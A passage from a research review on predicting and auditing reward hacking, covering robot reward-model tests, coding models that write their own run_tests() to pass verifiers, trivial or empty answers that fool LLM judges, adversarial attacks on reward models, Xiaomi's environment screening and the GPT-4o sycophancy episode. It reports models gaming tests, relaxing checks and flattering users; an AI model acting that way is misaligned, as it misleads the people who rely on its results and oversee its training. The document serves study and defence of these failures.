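| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.34 | Rise (made afterwards) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
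| Stacking, target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.19 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

All nine forecasts were correct, and the researchers made seven of them before training. They forecast a rise in three of those seven cases and no rise in the other four, so making the same forecast every time would have been right at most four times. The small increase with the repaired reward on the drawer task counts as no rise because training on the simulator's record produced the same increase.

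In the near-red stacking tests, Robometer scored a stack higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. When the decoy was in that position, training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, putting the target in the second position, training on Robometer eliminated decoy stacks and raised the success rate to 88%.

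The test with both decoys addresses the problem of shared parameters described earlier. Robometer gave the blue decoy low scores, so treating each colour separately would lead one to expect the policy to avoid the blue decoy but favour the near-red one. Luo and colleagues instead expected the policy to learn one choice of position for both colours. Robometer's average score across the two colours was higher for the target's position, so the researchers predicted that the target's share of stacks would rise with either decoy. It rose by 52 points with the near-red decoy and 47 with the blue one. Treating the colours separately would have given the wrong forecast for the near-red decoy, because it ignores whether the policy can tell them apart.

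These results depend heavily on the choice of comparison. If the researchers had compared wrong-object scores with the average of all attempts in every test, they would have been right in seven of the nine tests and wrongly predicted a rise in two of the stacking tests. If they had always compared them with successes, they would have missed the rise on the drawer task both with Robometer from the first starting policy and with its own recipe. They knew which comparison to use for stacking because they had watched the policy before training. On a new task, a developer might not know which attempts compete, and couldn't tell from the score averages alone. The nine tests also overlap heavily, since they cover only two tasks and eight of them use some form of Robometer.

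### How the check compared with AUC

To compare the check with AUC, Luo and colleagues used a simpler kind of training that kept the policy's weights fixed and learned only which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed it. On the drawer task with Robometer, they measured how far the mean score of wrong-object failures exceeded the overall mean. This gap had a correlation of 0.80 with the later rise in wrong-object failures, compared with only 0.10 for the AUC between successes and wrong-object failures.

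That AUC is the more informative of the two in the first table, so even an auditor who had separated out wrong-object failures could have picked a poor predictor. But there were only five such runs, too few to rule out chance even with a correlation of 0.80. The success rate also fell in all five. Wrong-object failures had the very highest scores, and this training optimised strongly enough for them to replace successes as well as other failures.

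The full tilt formula predicts the size of a change as well as its direction. Across 26 settings from both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms, its predictions of the change in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. However, the researchers set the tilt strength in each setting to match the reward gain from training. A developer would not know that gain in advance, so the result is better evidence that the formula is accurate than that developers could use it to forecast.

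They applied the formula in the same way to full training on the drawer task. Unlike reweighting, full training can also create new movements. With Robometer, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, and they rose by 10.2. It was less accurate when the reward was a small classifier they had trained on the simulator's labels. It predicted a 33-point rise in success, and the actual rise was 16 points.

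### Trials on a real robot and a repaired reward

The researchers also ran the trained drawer policies on a physical robot arm, without any further training. They used the starting policy and three trained policies for each reward, with 120 trials per row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
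| Trained on the repaired reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Before the trials, the researchers chose the difference in wrong-object failures between the second and third rows as their main measure. The difference was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real robot, but they are not a separate forecast of training, because all the training took place in simulation. When the researchers scored video of the starting policy's trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 overall, so the check would have led to the same warning using real images.

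The repair removes the score that a robot earns by moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and passes them to the same Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if it achieved nothing. On the drawer task, the repaired reward did as well as the simulator's record on both successes and wrong-object failures. On the stacking task, it raised success from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

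The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. The check forecasts only one kind of failure, and a reward that passes it can still damage the policy in another way. For example, the researchers tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This rule gives every wrong-object failure a score of zero, so the check would not flag it, and wrong-object failures became rarer. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer, and training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

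### Predicting when hacks will take over

A developer who expects a policy to exploit a scorer may still want to train until that happens. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict how long this takes for coding models. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step where at least half of the model's outputs are hacks.

Most of their runs use 992 programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the model's program, run_tests(), but does not include its code. The model can therefore write its own run_tests() that accepts anything and receive full reward from the verifier. The researchers recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes, meaning combinations of starting model, order of prompts, learning rate and number of outputs per prompt. The models were the versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

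Deng and colleagues found that measuring how often a model hacks before training is not enough to predict the onset. One model that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the onset than another that hacked less. The same starting model also reached it at very different times under different recipes, which the starting rate cannot explain because it was the same for all of them. Repeated runs of one recipe differed too.

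When hacking starts depends largely on luck, because the model first has to produce a hack by chance. If 1% of its outputs for a prompt are hacks, a batch of 16 outputs has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. This fits the researchers' finding that drawing more outputs per prompt can make hacking start earlier.

### How SimHack simulates a training run

SimHack does not simulate the neural network. For each prompt, it keeps only the probabilities that an output is correct, a hack or something else. It stores them as two log-odds, one for correct against other outputs and one for hacks against other outputs. Samples from the model before training set their initial values, and a simulated run then changes them in three steps that it repeats:

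1. It draws outputs for the next prompts in the training order, using the current probabilities.
2. It compares each output's reward with the rewards of the other outputs for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the log-odds for every prompt, including those not in the batch.

Let d be the total change so far in one of these log-odds. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

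new d = d + η × (a × d + b),

where η follows the learning rate, and a and b depend on the outputs drawn in the first step. The term a × d strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun. The term b can start a new one, so a rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacks more likely on another. SimHack learns how strongly each prompt influences the others by fitting a and b to the outputs recorded in earlier training runs.

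Suppose 1% of the outputs for a prompt are hacks, 9% are correct and 90% are neither. If training raises the log-odds of hacks by 3 and those of correct answers by 1, hacks reach 15%. If the log-odds of hacks rise by 5 instead, they reach 56%. A hack can therefore go from rare to dominant fairly quickly during training, and a small difference in when it first appears can shift the onset considerably.

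### How accurate the simulator was

For their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model with the same recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model 100 times each and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. These recipes changed the order of the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt or the learning rate. The researchers had already collected the real runs but did not use them for fitting, so the test used unseen data rather than future training runs.

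SimHack's median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When the researchers instead predicted the median of five real runs from the other five runs of the same recipe, the error was 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the eight recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

The simulator predicted better than real runs of the same recipe, but the comparison gave it an advantage. The median of five real runs varies a good deal by chance, and when real runs supply the prediction, chance affects both the prediction and the outcome. The median of 100 simulated runs is much steadier. Even a forecaster who knew only the exact typical onset for each recipe should do better than five real runs on this test.

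Both methods had an error of zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. This is probably because none of its runs reached the onset, and the researchers recorded the last training step for such runs. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. A developer who wants a safe point to stop also cares about how early the onset could come. The simulator and the five real runs were about equally accurate at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs reach the onset.

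To test one set of predictions, the researchers designed several prompt orders meant to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Before it began, accuracy was 4.7% higher in relative terms, counting only correct programs without a hack. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79.

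This is good evidence that SimHack can help choose a recipe, but the 96.6% is hard to interpret. The standard orders included one that deliberately put the prompts with the most hacks first. The comparison also leaves out the new designs that did poorly in simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from selecting designs in simulation and how much from the researchers' designs themselves.

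SimHack cannot forecast the first training run in a new environment, because it needs earlier runs on the same prompts and with the same loophole. It learns separate values for each prompt, so it has none for a new prompt. When Deng and colleagues studied a different loophole, in which the model memorises the example tests shown in the prompt, they refitted SimHack to runs with that loophole.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model, so the simulator is worthwhile for a developer who wants to compare several recipes. The 133 GPU-hours don't include generating the samples that set the starting probabilities. The researchers drew 1,024 outputs for each prompt, about a million in total, which is roughly 20 times as many as the larger model produces in an average training run.

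### Whether extra checks will stop the hacking

Developers can also try to suppress a hack after it appears. They often have a stronger verifier that catches the hack but costs too much to run on every output. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which outputs to send to the stronger verifier, and whether a measurement taken before training could predict if that choice would work.

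The training runs used either LeetCode with the run_tests() loophole or Countdown-Code, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target in its own file. Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint at which about a quarter of outputs were already hacks.

In GRPO, an output's advantage is its reward relative to the other outputs for the same prompt, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. Li and colleagues calculate the advantage mass on hacks, or hack mass, by adding up the advantages of all the hacks for a prompt, dividing by the number of outputs for that prompt, and summing the results over prompts. They do this after applying the planned checks and penalties, with the policy held fixed. The next update reinforces hacks on balance if the hack mass is positive and discourages them if it is negative.

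In a hypothetical example, three prompts have 16 outputs each. Two of the prompts each have four hacks and 12 failures, and the third has 12 hacks and four failures. With the rewards from the LeetCode experiment, an output that passes the weak verifier gets 3.5, a failure gets 0.5, and a hack that the strong verifier catches gets −2.5.

| Outputs that the strong verifier checks | Number of checks | Hack mass |
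|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.26 |
| All hacks for the third prompt | 12 | +0.42 |
| All hacks for the first two prompts | 8 | −0.42 |

The first two prompts need fewer checks, and checking them does more to reduce hacking. GRPO gives a hack a larger advantage when few other outputs for the prompt pass, so catching it reverses more of the push towards hacking. The researchers therefore recommend starting with the prompts that have the fewest passing outputs. In LeetCode, with enough checks for a third of the passing outputs, this order reduced hacks to at most 0.2% of outputs in the last ten steps in all three runs, compared with 36–52% when prompts were checked in random order.

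### How often the hack mass was right

Li and colleagues calculated the hack mass on about 1,000 prompts at the checkpoint where a run would start. They predicted that hacks would make up less than 2% of outputs in the last ten steps if the hack mass was negative, and 10% or more if it was positive. The forecast held in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded 16 of the forecasts in a dated log before training, and 13 of those held.

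The three misses among the 16 forecasts were fairly close. Two runs that were predicted to end below 2% ended at 2.2% and 3.4%. The third was predicted to end at 10% or more and ended at 7.9%, after hacking almost disappeared and then came back. When the researchers continued that run, they made a new forecast from its latest checkpoint, but did not count this forecast among the 16. They predicted less than 10%, but hacks rose to 40.5%.

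Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the hack mass with a simple baseline, but their list of the 16 runs makes a comparison possible. They predicted success for 12 plans and failure for four, and hacking ended below 2% in ten runs. Always predicting success would therefore have been right ten times, compared with 13 for the hack mass. The extra three are informative because they are failures that the hack mass correctly predicted, but with 16 runs this is a modest advantage. Some of the other 23 runs were easy to predict, such as one in which hacking persisted because the strong verifier checked nothing.

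The sign of the hack mass was more useful than its size. The researchers designed a plan that checked only some of a prompt's passing outputs and updated its choices during training. On fixed checkpoints, this plan gave a more negative hack mass than their recommended plan. In a preregistered test, it produced 47.8% hacks in the last ten steps of training, against 31.3% for the recommended plan, even though its hack mass stayed more negative throughout.

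This is partly because the hack mass leaves out how the network's parameters connect one output to another. Rewarding a correct answer can also make hacks more likely if the two share much of their text. Values close to zero were also unreliable. In two runs of another plan, the hack mass was −0.002, but hacking was not suppressed.

### Auditing the scorer together with the policy and the recipe

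A static audit of a scorer gives the same result no matter who trains against the scorer or how. In all three studies, the researchers kept the scorer fixed and got very different behaviour by changing something else.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Robometer, the starting policy and the near-red decoy | Which position held the target cube | Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% or fell from 18% to 0% |
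| Deng and colleagues | The verifier and the starting policy | The order of the training prompts | Onset came 96.6% later on average with the selected orders |
| Li and colleagues | Both verifiers, the starting checkpoint and the penalty | Which outputs the strong verifier checked | Hacks ended at no more than 0.2% or at 36–52% |

No single verdict on Robometer could have been right for both cube positions. The forecasts succeeded because they also used information about the policy and, in the two coding studies, about the training recipe. The developer of a reward model can report its accuracy once, but each user would have to make a forecast for their own policy. They would also have to repeat it after a substantial change to the policy, as the run in which hacking returned shows.

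More detailed forecasts need more information. The check on robot rewards needs labelled and scored attempts, and it predicts only a direction. The hack mass also depends on the training algorithm and the plan for extra checks, and it predicts whether hacking will be rare or common after 40 steps. SimHack needs earlier training runs as well, and it predicts roughly when hacks will take over.

All three methods also require the researchers to know the failure in advance and have a way to detect it. Luo and colleagues had to decide that opening the upper drawer was a separate kind of failure before they could compare its scores. The coding studies started with known loopholes. A different exploit would have counted among the other outputs, or even as correct, and none of the forecasts would have covered it.

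Even for a known loophole, the forecast depends on the definition of a hack. Deng and colleagues count a correct program as a hack if it comes with a run_tests() function that would accept wrong answers, whereas Li and colleagues count it as correct. In Li and colleagues' run without extra checks, 53% of outputs in the last ten steps were hacks by their own definition, but 98% defined their own tests. Under the broader definition, hacking could therefore begin much earlier in the same run.

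Forecasts about hacking can also be correct when the model fails in other ways. In one Countdown-Code run, a plan that used random checks brought hacks down to 2.2%, close to the forecast. But 23% of that model's answers to new problems were unusable, almost all because they hit the length limit. Li and colleagues note that their measures of hacking and correctness during training did not show that answers were getting longer.

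The evidence is narrow. The robot study used two tasks, and the largest language model in the coding studies had 4 billion parameters. Most runs in both coding studies involved the run_tests() loophole, so the studies provide much less evidence about other ways to cheat.

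## Audits that search for exploits

The forecasts in the previous section covered only failures the researchers already knew about. To find unknown failures, an auditor can run an optimiser that searches for outputs with high scores and low quality. This search resembles training more closely than a fixed test set of typical outputs does, because training also seeks extreme outputs.

A search also needs fewer labels. As shown earlier, an auditor who labels 500 random answers will probably miss the rare fabricated answer that scorer P overrates. If the auditor instead draws 5,000 answers and reads only the highest-scoring one, the chance of missing the fabrication is 0.7%. This audit uses best-of-N, a mild optimiser. Stronger searches can find answers that the base policy would almost never write, but training may never reach those answers.

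### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

The simplest method applies a fixed list of edits to existing test items. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos or quotation marks, and renaming variables in code. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original items lost its lead for 18 of the 28 kinds of edit.

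In RewardBench's maths items, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats exposed this flaw in the benchmark by cutting one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

An edit that changes a ranking reveals an error, but a policy may have no way to exploit it. Some of the edits change the user's prompt, which the policy does not control. Exploiting an error may also be harmless, as when a policy trained on the maths reward model might just learn to box its answers.

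Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. It was less accurate than a standard reward model in all four RewardBench categories, for example 66.4% against 70.6% on difficult chat questions, but more accurate on edited versions of those questions, at 57.7% against 54.1%. The researchers then used each reward model to select the best of 64 answers, and fine-tuned policies on the selected answers. A language model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, so a developer relying on the original benchmark would have chosen the wrong reward model. Wu and colleagues did not check whether policies trained on the standard reward model learned to exploit the weaknesses the edits exposed.

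### An audit built from a failed training run

Sometimes an exploit appears during training before an audit has found it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an RLVR run that used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the verifier, or judge. The judge received the question, the answer key and the policy's answer, and replied yes or no. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to announce a solution and then stop without giving one, and the judge kept accepting these answers.

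Based on this discovery, the researchers ran an audit that tried ten trivial answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five benchmarks. The table compares the results with accuracy on VerifyBench, the static verifier benchmark described earlier.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Trivial answers accepted, average | Trivial answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
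| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The first five judges score within two points of each other on VerifyBench, yet they accept between 0.1% and 67% of trivial answers. VerifyBench contains real attempts at the questions, so it doesn't measure how judges treat answers with no content.

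Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer trivial answers than those with 32 and 72 billion. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average error on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge given the question solves it and reports a match because its own solution agrees with the answer key.

The researchers built a repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 ordinary judgements and 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. None of the ten test answers appeared in the added data. The repair worked, but most of the improvement came from the ordinary judgements. The base model accepted 12.6% of trivial answers on average, while a judge trained only on the ordinary judgements accepted 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers mattered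 more in the worst case, where it cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

### A search and a training run against the same judge

The ten trivial answers came from a known failure and human guesswork. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) automated the search in *AdvJudge-Zero*, then trained policies to see which exploits the policies would find. Their program gives the judge a question and a cue that a solution follows, and collects the judge's most probable continuations, up to seven tokens long. It submits each continuation as an answer and keeps those that the judge accepts. Because the strings are fairly natural text, a policy might plausibly write them during training.

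In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge accepted at least one of up to several hundred strings on more than 90% of the prompts where it had correctly rejected a wrong answer. A typical single string worked on about 30% of prompts. When the researchers added the strings to the end of a wrong solution instead of replacing it, acceptance fell to 58.1% for the most vulnerable judge and to 23% or less for most judges.

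They then trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 maths problems, using GRPO and several judges. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

| Judge used in training | Maths prompts on which at least one string worked | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | None |
| general-verifier | 0.0% | 5 of 5 |

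The search correctly predicted the outcome for only the first of the three judges. Omni-Judge was vulnerable to text that imitates the hidden markers of a chat conversation, but the small policy never found this exploit. The general-verifier failed in a different way. When the policy submitted an unfinished solution, the verifier generated the missing answer and accepted it.

The researchers had found the strings on other judges and only transferred them to these two, which may explain part of the failure. When they ran the search on Omni-Judge itself, they found only 35 strings that fooled it, and none worked on more than one prompt. That fits the training outcome much better, since a string that works on only one prompt can't spread to others. For the general-verifier, a simpler audit might have given a warning. Zhao and colleagues found that a verifier of the same name accepted a blank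 space on 66.8% of problems from the same maths benchmark. But Li, Wu and Liu got almost no acceptances with the same ten trivial answers, perhaps because they used a different prompt.

Even for Qwen3-30B, the policies mostly found an exploit that the search had missed. Across 20 runs on two maths datasets, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty. The search only considered strings of at least one token, so it never tried an empty answer. Only about 2% of the accepted wrong answers resembled the chat imitations that the search had found.

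The search still helped repair the judge. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B to reject the strings, none of 20 new runs collapsed, compared with 8 of 20 before. The number of empty answers the judge accepted also fell from 11,594 to 74, although the search had never produced an empty answer. Training the judge to reject one kind of contentless answer apparently taught it to reject others.

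### Training a policy to attack a reward model

Reward models for open-ended answers have no answer key, so a search needs another way to tell a good high-scoring answer from a bad one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

target's score − λ × second model's score,

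as long as the target scores the answer above the base policy's average. They set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model considers terrible.

Adv-RM was used to attack three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Human annotators judged 50 pairs of answers per method to see how often the target preferred the worse answer. With Adv-RM, the three targets did so in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The rate was only 18–24% for ordinary policies trained on the same targets, even after three times as much training as gave the best results.

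Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of the three reward models it targeted. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Policies trained normally often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The search was therefore a poor predictor of what normal training would produce, at least over the training lengths tested.

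As with the judges, the exploits were more useful for repairing the reward model. The researchers added about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected answers, trained a new reward model, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. The process took about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

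On RewardBench, a static audit, the repaired reward model scored only slightly higher than the conventional one, 84.0% against 83.3%. A developer comparing these scores would have had little reason to expect training runs with the two models to differ so much.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Adv-RM relies on the idea that two reward models will disagree about an answer unlike those in their training data. Bukharin and colleagues tested this, using a trusted reward model to measure quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 on ordinary answers from the base policy, but −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Disagreement can therefore flag extreme answers for closer inspection, but it barely helps to tell which ordinary answers are better. Subtracting it from the reward throughout training may mostly add noise.

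*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models into an ensemble reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Adv-RM cannot find these shared errors. The attacker loses reward whenever the second model also scores an answer highly, so it learns to avoid exploits that work on both models. For example, if both models learned from annotators who prefer flattery, training will not push the attacker towards flattery.

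### A hacker and an auditor trained together

A later method trains two networks against each other to detect exploits of a single reward model from its internal activations (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*). The Hacker is a language model trained to earn high scores without being detected by the Auditor. The Auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. It learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious high-scoring answers by the Hacker. As the Auditor improves, the Hacker has to look for exploits that are harder to detect.

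The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it in ordinary RLHF. The policy receives

reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ,

where a larger γ punishes suspicious answers more. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, while one at 20% keeps 4%.

They compared this with other methods on three known problems: sycophancy, excessive length, and programs that pass visible tests by cheating. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

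| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Programs that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

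The ensemble removed about half of the rise in sycophancy and less than a third of the rise in cheating. This agrees with the 2023 finding, and Beigi and colleagues likewise blame biases that the reward models share.

In the fifth row, retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced all three problems, so the Hacker must have found some of the exploits that ordinary training finds. This is plausible because the Hacker started from the same model as the trained policy and was subject to a KL penalty. But 32.3% of programs still cheated, so either the Hacker's answers lacked some exploits or the reward model failed to learn from them. The Auditor did better with the same Hacker, which suggests that missing examples were not the only problem.

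An Auditor is much less useful against exploits unlike those it trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, had an AUC of about 0.76. The AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when only the training or only the test involved cheating programs. A detector can therefore be trusted on a kind of task only if the search covered that kind.

Freezing the Auditor adds another assumption, that it will keep detecting exploits while the policy trains. The researchers expect it to because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than a Hacker trying to evade it. Their results support this for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, could still learn to get past the frozen Auditor.

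### Screening training environments at Xiaomi

Coding agents can exploit the environment as well as the scorer. An environment contains the code that the agent must repair, the tools it may use and the tests that determine its reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes a search for exploits before large-scale reinforcement learning. In early experiments, the team's agents often downloaded a published fix, which passed the tests, instead of working out their own.

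The team first removed build logs, leftover files and later versions of the code that might reveal the solution, and restricted network access. They then gave a "hack agent" examples of known exploits and told it to look for more. It found many that the team had not seen in training or covered in the cleanup. The team fixed these and ran the agent again, and it found further weaknesses. The share of environments it could hack fell over successive rounds, and the team stopped when it could no longer hack any.

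During the final training run, the share of attempts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2% for both models. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so a 1% share would mean 250 hacks per step. Since the last screening had ended without a successful exploit, any successful hacks must have used routes the hack agent missed. The team had expected this and kept auditing the agents' work throughout training.

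These figures are Xiaomi's own and count only hacks its graders detected. The grader used during training confirmed a hack when it found evidence that the agent had relied on an outside or leaked answer, so it may not have counted other faults. In separate reviews, the team found that policies trained without this grader increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed checks or changed settings specifically for the evaluation.

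The low rate also cannot show how much the screening helped, because other safeguards were in place. The grader gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero, which discouraged the policy from repeating them, and earlier training had included examples of the model correcting its own attempts to hack. Measuring the effect of screening would require a comparison run in the original environments with these other safeguards unchanged.

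### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for exploits puts an upper limit only on the searcher's own success rate. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, that rate is probably below 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. A trained policy that was equally good at hacking could still succeed about 25 times in 25,000 attempts, and training would reward each success. The 0.1% limit does not apply to a policy that is better at hacking than the searcher.

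Agents' behaviour can also change suddenly as they become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four environments with flawed rewards. They varied the agents' ability by changing network size, training time, how finely the agents could control their actions and how clearly they could observe their surroundings. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once ability passed a threshold. An auditor who searched only with agents below that threshold would find no exploit, and might see no trend that warned of one.

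More recent experiments with language models show that greater ability does not always lead to more hacking. When Li, Wu and Liu replaced their policy with a larger one of 7 billion parameters, the unrepaired Qwen3-30B judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, compared with an average of 655 for the smaller policy. The larger policy solved more problems correctly, so exploiting the judge could add less to its reward. But greater ability can also make an exploit possible. In the earlier maths experiment, the researchers suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the ordinary verifier.

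A developer learns more from a search that finds no exploits if the searcher is at least as capable as the policy is likely to become, and has the same tools and at least as many attempts. The final policy does not exist before training, but the developer can repeat the search during training, using the latest checkpoint as the searcher. Each search covers roughly what the policy can do at that point, so the developer can fix an exploit before training makes it common.

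## Evidence from laboratories' training runs and public leaderboards

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and the researchers often planted the errors themselves. Companies that build widely used models optimise much harder. Enough detail is now public about several of their cases to compare what a check covered with what happened afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

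On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday and finished about a day later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains each update by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the weight of each signal shapes the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal,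 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. In a made-up example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4. Any two of the changes leave the flattering answer 0.2 points behind, but all three put it 0.2 ahead, and by the covariance rule even weak optimisation will then make it more common. A developer who only tested each change on its own would pass all three.

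Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure even if its answers haven't improved, so this part of the test was close to measuring the proxy reward again.

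No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had research projects on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the version, known internally as HH, felt off, and that, according to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed a problem that the metrics had missed.

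A better check could very probably have caught the model's sycophancy before release. The model was already trained, so OpenAI only had to test it, and researchers had published tests for sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it is adding such tests to its release process.

It is less certain that an audit of the reward signals could have predicted the problem before training. Human ratings are known to favour agreement, so there was reason to check for flattery. An auditor would have had to score flattering and candid answers with all the signals combined at their final weights. OpenAI has not published such scores, or results from a training run without the thumbs-up signal. The update also can't have caused all of the model's flattery, since The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems too.

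### The goblin habit

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reported that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, had increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced part of the cause to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. OpenAI had known about sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update, but it had no such warning about these metaphors.

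The reward model for this personality scored answers that mentioned creatures above similar answers that did not, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. OpenAI then used outputs from the trained models to fine-tune new ones, which spread the habit further.

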